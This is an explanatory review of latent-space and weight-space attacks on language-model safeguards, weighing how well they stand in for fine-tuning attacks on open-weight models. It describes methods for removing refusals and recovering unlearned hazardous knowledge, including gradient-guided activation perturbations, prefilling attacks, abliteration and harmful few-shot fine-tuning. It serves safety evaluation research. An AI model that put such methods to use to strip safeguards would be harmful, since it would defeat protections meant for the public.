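# Latent-space and weight-space attacks as proxies for fine-tuning and tampering threats

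## Open-weight safeguards and what a proxy test is meant to tell

Latent-space and weight-space attacks test a language model's safeguards by altering the model itself rather than the text a user types into it. They matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Anyone who has such a model can fine-tune it, or briefly train it further, and some fine-tuning removes the safeguards while leaving the model's abilities in place. There are far more ways to fine-tune a model than an evaluator can try, so some evaluators use a proxy test. They disturb the model's internals in a more limited way that takes fewer resources, then estimate from the result how well the safeguards would withstand fine-tuning. The proxy's usefulness depends on how accurate that estimate is.

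### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, or vectors, and processes them through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, and there are often billions of them. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) likened them to knobs and dials in a machine. The activations, or latents, are the intermediate results, with one vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Activations change with the prompt, but the weights stay the same until somebody trains or edits the model.

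At each training step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with far fewer examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs much less because it freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a correction. The layer then computes with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. For a correction of rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

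### What a developer loses on release

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can filter prompts and answers, watch accounts for misuse, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. It loses most of this control when it releases the weights, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Because filters are separate programs, anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The developer also can no longer see the prompts or withdraw the model. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it was sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

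The safeguard therefore has to be in the weights, which the adversary controls. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tampering attacks, assumes an attacker who can read and change every weight and activation, uses whichever attack works best, and wants the model to remain competent afterwards. A developer can also erode a model's refusals by accident while adapting it to a harmless task. WXXI News reported that over 6,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face had been deliberately modified through "abliteration", a weight edit that removes the ability to refuse, up from about 600 in 2024. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. On that view, developers can at most increase the effort an attack requires, so tests should measure that effort.

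The obvious way to find out what tampering could do to an open-weight model is to attack the model before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). It fine-tuned the model for maximum ability in biology and cybersecurity and found that the result still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

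One obstacle to testing against fine-tuning attacks is the compute required, because the outcome can depend on an attack's learning rate, length, training algorithm or dataset. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 configurations for each pairing of 21 models with nine attacks, more than 7,500 trials in all, and those models had at most about 8 billion parameters. But a smaller search risks overstating a defence's strength. Papers on defences often report resistance to adversarial fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, whereas Casper and colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art defences withstand only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. They add that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attack configurations an evaluator needs and which are redundant. Evaluators who use a proxy are betting that one attack requiring little compute gives most of the information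 that many compute-intensive ones would.

### Suppressing a behaviour and deleting a capability

Refusal training fine-tunes a model to turn down harmful requests but leaves in place any hazardous knowledge it absorbed in its original training. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It retrains a few layers so that hazardous text produces oversized activations pointing in a fixed random direction, while ordinary text produces activations close to the original ones. Later layers then have trouble processing the hazardous text. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1%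 to 57.1%.

The argument for unlearning over refusal is that a user who tricks an unlearned model into cooperating gets nothing useful, but this holds only if the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues had some evidence that it was. Linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. On two sample questions, an automated search for adversarial prompts broke the original Yi-34B model within 50 steps but got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But RMU changes only three layers, and they conceded that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They also left relearning in open-weight models outside their threat model, so "knowledge removal" is best read as a description of what the method aims to do.

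A developer can also filter hazardous text out of the original training data, so there is less to remove later. Casper and colleagues cite filtered models that withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, though one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also still answer questions using a textbook that someone puts in its prompt.

A proxy that works for refusal safeguards might well fail for unlearning. A refusal safeguard leaves the knowledge in the weights, so any attack only has to elicit it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge, so a general perturbation of the activations can elicit only what the weights still contain, whereas fine-tuning on biology papers can also reteach what was removed.

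### How to score an attack

For knowledge removal, the outcome measure is the gain in accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, a set of 3,668 expert-written questions with four options each. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge but stop short of the most dangerous material. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and found that Zephyr-7B did about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public score tracks the knowledge of most concern. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help one, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

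The gain is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it, in percentage points. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 70% on WMDP-Bio. Their best RMU version scored 26% before tampering and 57% after the most effective attack, a gain of 31 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed. Gains need to be read alongside the starting accuracy, because a model that still scores 60% after poor unlearning can regain only about 10 points, and on gain alone it would look more robust than a thoroughly unlearned model that regains 30. Che and colleagues therefore gave poorly unlearned models less weight in their analysis. They also optimised each attack to work on any prompt, so that a rise in accuracy would reflect recovered knowledge and not a disturbance that forces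 a particular answer.

For refusal safeguards the measure is the StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

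Under the StrongREJECT rubric, a refusal scores 0, and an answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. Compliant gibberish also scores 0, which is the rubric's main advantage over older measures, many of which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues compared both approaches with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.012 for the rubric. Phrase matching also tended to rank jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat refusals) in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, against 0.85 for the rubric. A proxy study that relied on phrase matching could therefore reach wrong conclusions because of its scoring method alone.

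Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the problem persists. Translating requests into low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by phrase matching, but only 2.7% of the time when scored by a judge following the StrongREJECT criteria. On one of their three models, 31 of 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English. They also note that an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Comparisons between latent and fine-tuning attacks therefore have to give both the same number of tries. The choice of judge matters too, since StrongREJECT comes both as a rubric for a large model and as a small fine-tuned model. For malicious attacks on the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues got an average score of 0.85 with the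 rubric and 0.76 with the small model.

Neither outcome measure is informative without a measure of utility, the model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues set their search to maximise only the StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may comply with every request but give an attacker little help. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value.

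Damage can flatter a defence too. TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated tampering, had the best result of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested: 28% on WMDP-Bio before attack and only 36% after the most effective tampering attack. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model struggled to produce fluent text. Their unlearning score catches this:

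unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in utility) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

Utility here is a weighted average of MMLU, AGIEval, and MT-Bench, with MT-Bench counting for half. A perfect method scores 1. TAR lowered hazardous accuracy by 42 points but also lowered utility by about 38, so it scored 0.09, compared with 0.84 for RMU.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

A latent attack optimises a change to a model's embeddings or hidden activations and leaves its weights unchanged. Suppose an evaluator runs a latent attack on a set of models, with results L, and then fine-tunes the same models, with results F. People who call the latent attack a proxy for fine-tuning may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

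The modest claim is about *ranking*, that models with a higher L also have a higher F. L could be a tenth of F on every model and still rank them perfectly, which would be enough to choose between two defences or to decide which models deserve a full fine-tuning test. Support for this claim would come from running both attacks on models with many different defences and computing a rank correlation. The 65 unlearned models of Che and colleagues come from just eight methods, with eight checkpoints of each and one extra, and they warn that the data points are not independent. Including defences so weak that every attack beats them can also produce a correlation, even if the proxy can't separate defences that looked equally good beforehand, which is where it would be useful.

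A stronger claim is that the test is *conservative*, meaning that L is at least as high as F on every model, so the test never understates the danger. Correlation is no evidence for this. Checking it requires measuring L and F on the same models and the same scale, with the same limit on lost utility and the strongest fine-tuning attack the evaluator can run, and then counting the exceptions. A conservative test can still be useless for ranking safeguards, as it would be if it broke all of them completely. Che and colleagues tested a similar claim, but with fine-tuning as the proxy for unforeseen prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models, and at least as well on 60 of 65 against attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. This is plausible, since someone who can change the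 weights has more power than someone who can only write prompts. Using a latent attack as a conservative proxy for fine-tuning is harder to justify, because the narrower intervention, which lasts only while the evaluator applies it, would have to do at least as much damage as the broader one.

The strongest claim is that a model which passes the test is safe. To support it, an evaluator needs a pass mark, a reason to think that any harm below the mark is tolerable, and grounds for believing that no fine-tuning within a real adversary's means would push the model over it. A conservative test would not be enough, because it is conservative only relative to the fine-tuning attacks that somebody ran, and an adversary can train for longer or on other data. The claim is hard to support even with direct fine-tuning tests. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*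 (2025), Casper argued that resistance to few-shot fine-tuning (tens to hundreds of examples, and at most a few dozen steps) could be the basis of a safety case for a closed-weight model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. For open weights, Casper proposed the weaker case that the model is "probably not worse than pre-existing alternatives". This caution is partly due to the low cost of attacks, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A latent test has a further weakness, because a model might withstand it and then give way to fine-tuning, which would make the result a false pass.

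Ranking needs the least evidence of the three, so it makes sense to start there. The central question is whether the success of latent attacks predicts the success of fine-tuning attacks across models with different defences.

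## Testing a safeguard by perturbing activations

A latent attack treats a model as two functions that run one after the other. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations at a chosen layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into probabilities for the output. The evaluator leaves both functions as they are, adds a vector δ to the activations that pass between them, and searches for the δ that makes a suppressed behaviour most likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, set out this search for a single prompt. For N prompts that share one perturbation, it becomes

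minimise over δ: (1/N) × Σᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The target ỹᵢ is the output the evaluator wants for prompt xᵢ, such as the right answer to a biology question or the opening of a compliant reply. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that output, so a low loss means the behaviour has become likely. ‖δ‖ is the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the maximum length the evaluator allows.

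The usual search method is projected gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss would change if each entry of δ changed slightly, moves δ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and checks the length of δ. If ε is 6 and a step brings δ to length 8, the program multiplies every entry by 0.75, which brings δ back to the limit. After a set number of steps, the evaluator freezes δ and measures the gain on questions not used in the search.

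Che and colleagues ran two such attacks on their unlearned models, one on the embeddings and one at layer 5. Every WMDP-Bio question in their test follows the same one-line instruction, and they perturbed only the activations of that line. They searched for the perturbations using 64 biology questions that they kept out of the scoring.

The choice of target response affects how often a perturbation produces harmful answers. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) perturbed activations for the same harmful requests using the gradient for either a compliant opening or a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perturbations based on the compliant opening produced harmful answers to 82% of requests at the most vulnerable layer, compared with 49% for those based on the refusal.

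### Embeddings or a middle layer

Embeddings are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer processes them. Someone typing a prompt can only use the vectors in the model's vocabulary, but an embedding attack can use any vector. If the size of the perturbation is unlimited, an embedding attack can therefore reproduce any prompt attack of the same length and position. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured the effect of this extra freedom on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Controlling one output token took about eight input tokens when Fort swapped tokens, but about a twenty-fourth of one token's activations when Fort set those directly.

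A perturbation at a middle layer bypasses the earlier layers. Sheshadri and colleagues expected this to help because later activations represent more abstract features, so a small change there might correspond to something like "this request is harmless", while a change to the embeddings would alter a word. They found that perturbing several layers, each with its own ε, usually worked better than perturbing one.

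For unlearned models, it also matters which layers the unlearning changed. The RMU models of Che and colleagues differ from the original in layers 5 to 7. A perturbation at layer 5 enters around where those changes begin, so it might steer the computation before they disrupt it. A perturbation at layer 20 can only use the information that remains after the edited layers. A model could therefore look robust at one layer and weak at another, and an evaluator who tests only one layer can't tell which case applies.

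### When the perturbation supplies the answer

The most serious objection to using latent attacks as a measurement is answer-forcing, in which a strong enough perturbation dictates an output that the model did not "know". Fort drew random strings of tokens, which no model could have learned, and optimised the activations of the first few tokens of a random context until the model continued with exactly the chosen string. In Pythia-1.4B, controlling the activations of a single token was enough to dictate about 120 output tokens half the time. If an evaluator searched for a perturbation δ that produced the right answer to one question, the answer would therefore not show that the model knew it.

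A universal perturbation, meaning one δ that has to work for every prompt, makes forcing harder. Fort found that the number of tokens under control follows

t = κ × a / n

where a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker sets, n is the number of different context-and-target pairs that the same perturbation has to serve, and κ is a constant for the model, about 120 for Pythia-1.4B. Control is a fixed budget, and each extra prompt takes a share of it. This is why Che and colleagues made their attacks universal.

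But universality alone is probably not enough. With a = 1 and n = 64, the formula gives almost two tokens per question, and a multiple-choice answer needs only one. The instruction line that Che and colleagues perturbed is a dozen or so tokens long, which would raise this to more than 20 tokens per question. This is a rough extrapolation, since Fort tested only up to n = 8, used small models and didn't limit the size of the perturbation. Still, it suggests that a universal perturbation could store the answers to all 64 search questions. Testing on held-out questions rules this out, because stored answers don't help with new questions.

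They don't rule out shortcuts, though. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) studied a close relative of the embedding attack. They optimised prompt vectors to draw facts out of the language model BERT, using separate sets of facts for the search and the test. They then ran the same search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which held no learned facts, and it still got some of the test facts right. The vectors had picked up regularities in the data, such as which answer is most common for a given type of question. A simple word-counting classifier trained only on the search facts got 24.6% of the test facts right.

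O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. A perturbation that only made an unlearned model prefer long answers could therefore raise its score by about 20 points. Held-out questions would not expose this, because the shortcut works on them too.

O'Brien and colleagues also have the best evidence that something like this happens in practice. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, then attacked them with universal perturbations at five layers. They scored the attacks on a multiple-choice test, which excluded questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and on a cloze test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The attacks were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed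 on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations taught the models general heuristics for multiple-choice questions. That seems the most likely explanation, although the cloze test is also harder, so it might miss weak knowledge that the multiple-choice test picks up.

An evaluator could adapt the random-weights control of Zhong and colleagues by running the same latent attack on a model that never learned the hazardous material and treating that model's gain as the part due to shortcuts. A model trained on filtered data is a better control than one with random weights, because it can read the questions and exploit any pattern in them. If an unlearned model gains 25 points and the control gains 15, only about 10 points are good evidence of surviving knowledge.

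### One perturbation for all prompts, or a new one for each

Unlike a universal attack, an individual attack searches for a new δ for every prompt. It has more freedom and should lower the loss further, but the search uses the same question that the evaluator wants to score. Because there are no held-out questions, the choice of target text has to prevent answer-forcing. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised towards an affirmative opening that does not contain the answer, so the model has to supply the content.

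One test used 55 questions on a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. The best individual attack, which used a separate perturbation for each question, raised this to 25.5%. The best universal attack, which used one perturbation for all the questions, raised it to 30.9%. Attacks that used more tokens did worse. The search evidently overfitted to producing the affirmative opening, which made the answers after it worse, and using one perturbation for every question limited this overfitting. When the search for a universal attack used only a quarter of the questions, the model still answered 28.6% of the rest correctly.

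These figures overstate what the perturbation contributed. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if the right answer appeared at least once among many outputs. When they sampled the unlearned model 100 times per question without perturbation, it answered 27.8% of them, so most of the apparent recovery might have come from repeated sampling.

Refusal safeguards give another reason to expect one perturbation to work on many prompts. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors (fixed vectors that developers add to activations to change a model's behaviour) partly overlap with a single direction that governs refusal, and that adding them changes how often attacks succeed. If refusal depends largely on one direction, optimising a universal δ only requires finding that direction. Knowledge of biology has no obvious equivalent, so the failure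 of a universal attack is weaker evidence of robustness for an unlearned model than for a refusal-trained one.

### Why one number is not enough

The limit ε has no natural unit. Activations differ in length between layers and between models, and RMU is designed to enlarge them for hazardous text, so the same ε can disturb one model heavily and another only slightly. Reporting ε as a fraction of the typical activation length is more informative. Gu and colleagues come close to this by rescaling each perturbation to the mean and standard deviation of the activations at that layer. This makes the perturbation exactly as long as the activation vector it changes, although they describe the resulting shifts as small.

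Neither Schwinn and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues limited the size of their perturbations. That is reasonable for finding out whether any perturbation can produce a behaviour, but it does not show how firmly the safeguard suppresses that behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether more robust models need larger perturbations.

A curve of score against ε shows both how large a perturbation must be to raise the score and how far the score then rises. Suppose model A stays at 26% on WMDP-Bio until ε reaches 4 and then jumps to 60%, while model B starts to climb at ε = 1 and levels off at 40%. A looks safer than B at ε = 2 but less safe at ε = 6. Testing at either value alone would give a clear ranking that the other value reverses, which is a serious problem for a proxy whose main use may be ranking models.

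The curve is also a check on the search. A larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the lowest achievable loss on the search questions can't rise as ε grows. If the measured loss does rise, the search has failed to find the best δ, and a low score might reflect the failed search more than the model. The score on held-out questions can still fall at large ε, because a larger perturbation can overfit the search questions more easily.

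The effort spent searching for a perturbation can matter as much as the perturbation's size. Gu and colleagues compared random perturbations with gradient-guided ones on 100 harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random perturbations succeeded on 41% of requests at the best single layer, and gradient-guided ones on 82%. An evaluator who tried only random noise would have overestimated the model's robustness.

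The number of layers tried has a similar effect. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, so trying each one gives the evaluator 28 attempts at every request. Random perturbations succeeded on 45% of requests at the best layer, but on 89% if a success at any layer counted. With gradient guidance, the any-layer rate reached 100%, a ceiling at which the measure can't distinguish between models. Searches that take very little compute can also reach this ceiling. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, 2026) eventually got unsafe responses to every prompt in a standard benchmark from all six models tested, using only random noise on the embeddings.

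### What a latent test costs and what it offers

One reason to use a proxy is to save compute, but latent attacks used more compute than fine-tuning in two of the three available comparisons. Che and colleagues used 600 forward passes (running the model) and 600 backward passes (computing gradients) for each latent or embedding attack. They report 1 to 16 of each for few-shot fine-tuning, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps. Even compared with a 50-step run, the latent attack used 12 times as many passes. They caution that the number of passes is an imperfect measure because the attacks used texts of different lengths. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their embedding attack took about seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack.

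Schwinn and colleagues found the opposite. On Llama 2, fine-tuning for 50 iterations produced an 88.8% success rate on unseen harmful requests. A universal embedding attack matched that rate after 30 iterations, reached 93.6% after 90, and used a quarter of the memory. Their test was easier to pass, though, because they counted any response without stock refusal phrases as a success, which tends to overstate harm. Making a model start to comply also takes less searching than recovering facts that a developer has tried to remove.

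The fairest comparison is probably between one run of the embedding attack and a whole fine-tuning evaluation. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack but only one of the embedding attack, because it takes so much compute. One embedding run takes seven to eight times as much compute as one fine-tuning run, but only about a fifth as much as a 40-run search. The saving disappears if the embedding attack needs a search of its own, which at 40 configurations would take as much compute as 280 to 320 fine-tuning runs. The difference in tuning also affects how to interpret their finding that the embedding attack did comparatively little harm to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, since it compares one untuned attack with the best of 40 tuned ones.

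Even if a few steps of fine-tuning take less compute, the best reason to run a latent attack is that it adds very little new information to the model. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 400 biology texts of up to 512 tokens each, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million. If accuracy rises after training on that much text, the model might have recovered old knowledge or learned it from the new data. A perturbation of a dozen token positions holds far less information. By Fort's formula, it could dictate perhaps 1,400 tokens, or a couple of pages of text. If a latent attack restores accuracy across hundreds of unseen questions, and a control model shows no similar gain, the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

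A failed latent attack is much weaker evidence that a safeguard works than a successful attack is that it doesn't. An attack can fail because the knowledge is gone, but it can also fail because the perturbation limit ε was too small, the attack targeted the wrong layer, or the search got stuck.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) puts the same search inside a training loop. Sheshadri and colleagues give the model's weights, θ, the following objective:

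minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the safe response to prompt xᵢ, and δᵢ is the perturbation that an inner search has found to make the harmful response ỹᵢ likely. In each round, the program first holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that best elicits harm. It then holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe response despite it. The next round starts a new search against the updated model. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers and also train on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities.

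The defence works well against attacks through the prompt. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This attack succeeded 48.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 13.5% of the time after refusal training, and 6.8% of the time after refusal training combined with adversarial training on embeddings and hidden layers. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In experiments on Llama 2, the combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while a method that searches for adversarial text took more than 6,500 times as much.

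LAT is based on the assumption that a model that withstands perturbed activations will also withstand other kinds of attack. Using a latent test as a proxy relies on a similar assumption. O'Brien and colleagues point out that combining LAT with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations for harmful text, gives an algorithm similar to TAR. The main difference is that TAR's simulated adversary changes the weights. LAT's assumption does not always hold, since fine-tuning can still undo the safeguards of LAT-trained models.

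In LAT, ε sets the strength of the adversary that the model learns to withstand, and developers choose very different values. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses an ε of 2.0 and 8 search steps per round, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 and 16 steps. A latent test with the same layers and ε as the training mostly measures whether the training succeeded. To learn anything about other attacks, an evaluator has to perturb layers that the training did not perturb, use a larger ε and search for longer.

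## Testing a safeguard by perturbing weights without training

An evaluator can also perturb a model's weights without training it, by adding random noise, rounding the weights or pruning them (setting some to zero). In their simplest forms, these methods need no gradients and no harmful training examples. Like fine-tuning, and unlike latent attacks, they change the weights. But random noise doesn't push the weights in a particular direction the way training data do.

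### The random-direction test

The test starts with a model's weights θ and a random direction d, which has one entry, drawn from a normal distribution, for every weight. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, rescaled this direction layer by layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

The part of d̂ that belongs to layer i is then exactly as long as that layer's weights. They moved the model along this direction by different amounts α and measured

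f(α) = S(θ + α d̂)

where S is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by a tenth of its own length. Without the rescaling, the same noise could swamp a layer with small weights and barely affect one with large weights, so curves from different models would not be comparable.

Peng and colleagues ran the test on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, with 80 harmful requests at each of about 20 values of α. All four models refused about as reliably as before close to α = 0, but beyond a certain distance their harmful compliance rose almost like a step. Peng and colleagues named the flat region around α = 0 the "safety basin". Llama-2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed much more gradually along the same kind of path. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter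 version.

Part of the step is an artefact of scoring, because Peng and colleagues used phrase matching, which counted the word fragments that Llama-2 produced at α = ±0.5 as harmful compliance. But the model stopped refusing while it was still fluent. At α = −0.25, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly and began a fluent answer to a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. (The answer opened with advice to identify the needs of the people you are helping, so it would probably score low on the StrongREJECT rubric.) Scoring with a classifier, Llama Guard 2, instead of phrase matching gave a similar basin.

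### Does the basin predict fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues summarise the curve in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of 100 − f(α), for α spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, over the points where f(α) < 100

Peng and colleagues average the score over three random directions, and a higher score is meant to indicate a safer model. Because the formula excludes points where every attack succeeds, it measures the basin's depth and largely ignores its width. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and nothing beyond scores 100, as does a model that stops refusing at α = 0.05. They leave a measure of width to future work, although width seems at least as relevant to how far fine-tuning must move a model before its refusals fail.

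The evidence that VISAGE predicts harm from fine-tuning comes from only two models. Llama-2 scored 85.3 on VISAGE and Vicuna scored 73.3. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of both models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then tested them with 520 harmful requests. Llama-2 complied with 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4% of the requests, and Vicuna with 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7%. Llama-2, which had the higher score, complied less often each time, by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

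This is very weak evidence even for the claim that VISAGE ranks models correctly. A score unrelated to fine-tuning would rank two models correctly half the time. The compliance rates before fine-tuning, 0.2% for Llama-2 and 2.5% for Vicuna, gave the same order without any perturbation. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to break the safeguards of the model with the better score, so a high VISAGE score is not evidence that a model is safe to release.

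The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Removing it lowered the VISAGE score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 20.8, a far larger difference than that between Llama-2 and Vicuna. Anyone who downloads a model can choose its system prompt, so evaluators using VISAGE should report the lowest score over several prompts. Peng and colleagues give two values for Vicuna with its default prompt, 73.3 and 77.4, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

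### Why random noise misses the harmful directions

It may seem odd that a model can withstand random changes to every weight and then lose its refusals after training on ten examples. The explanation is probably geometric. Let h be a direction in which refusals break down quickly, and let n be the number of weights. The component of a random direction along h averages

√(2 / (πn))

of its length. For 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001. If fine-tuning breaks a model by moving it a distance r along h, random noise would have to be about 100,000 times as long to push the model equally far that way, and noise on that scale would probably destroy the model first.

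There is surely more than one harmful direction, but a random perturbation would still mostly miss them. If there are k independent ones, about √(k/n) of the perturbation's length lies among them, which is only 1.2% when k is a million. Drawing more random directions hardly helps, because the chance that any given one has even 1% of its length along h is roughly e^(−350,000). Peng and colleagues found that three random directions gave nearly the same average as eight. This doesn't show that three directions cover the space, since we would expect the same result if nearly all random directions missed the harmful ones.

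A random direction is almost at right angles to the path of fine-tuning, so Peng and colleagues plotted that path using the line between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Each pass through the harmful data took Llama-2 further from its starting point until it left the basin. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept it inside, with compliance still near zero. The plot describes the effect of fine-tuning well, but an evaluator can draw it only after running the attack that the proxy was supposed to replace.

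In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared weight-space directions chosen for their meaning. They defined the alignment direction as the weights of the safety-trained model minus those of the model before safety training. To find harmful directions, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and recorded how the weights changed. The model stayed safe over large moves along the alignment direction but only over small ones along the harmful directions. The landscape is therefore anisotropic, meaning the distance to the edge of the basin depends on direction. Moves along the alignment direction also have a limit, since subtracting the full difference from the safety-trained weights recovers the model from before safety training.

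Yang and colleagues also claim that directions at right angles to the alignment direction are dangerous in general. That seems too broad, because almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to it, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate random directions well, so the dangerous ones must be a small subset. Yang and colleagues support their claim with cosine similarities to the alignment direction, which averaged 0.0006 for the harmful directions and 0.0085 for the random ones. Both sets are almost at right angles to it, and the second value is hard to explain, since random directions among 7 billion weights should give about 0.00001. The difference in how far the model could move is better evidence of anisotropy than the cosines.

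*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the direction of a weight change matters. Adding random noise to every weight in the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a total change of length 404, lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The unlearning method RMU changed the same model by a length of just 26, about a fifteenth as much, but lowered its accuracy to 47.9%, a drop five times as large. RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 0.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the noise.

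Curvature gives another way to put the same point. If g is the gradient of a loss that measures the safeguard's failure and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, a small change δ alters the loss by about

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For random noise, the first term averages to zero, and the second depends on the average curvature over all n directions. Fine-tuning follows the gradient and can exploit a few unusually steep or sharply curved directions. A model whose loss is flat on average but very steep in a few directions would therefore pass a random-noise test and fail quickly under fine-tuning. As with latent attacks, a failed attempt to break the safeguard is only weak evidence that it works.

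### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. People routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware. As a test of unlearning, it has an advantage over random noise because the rounding can cancel the small changes that unlearning made.

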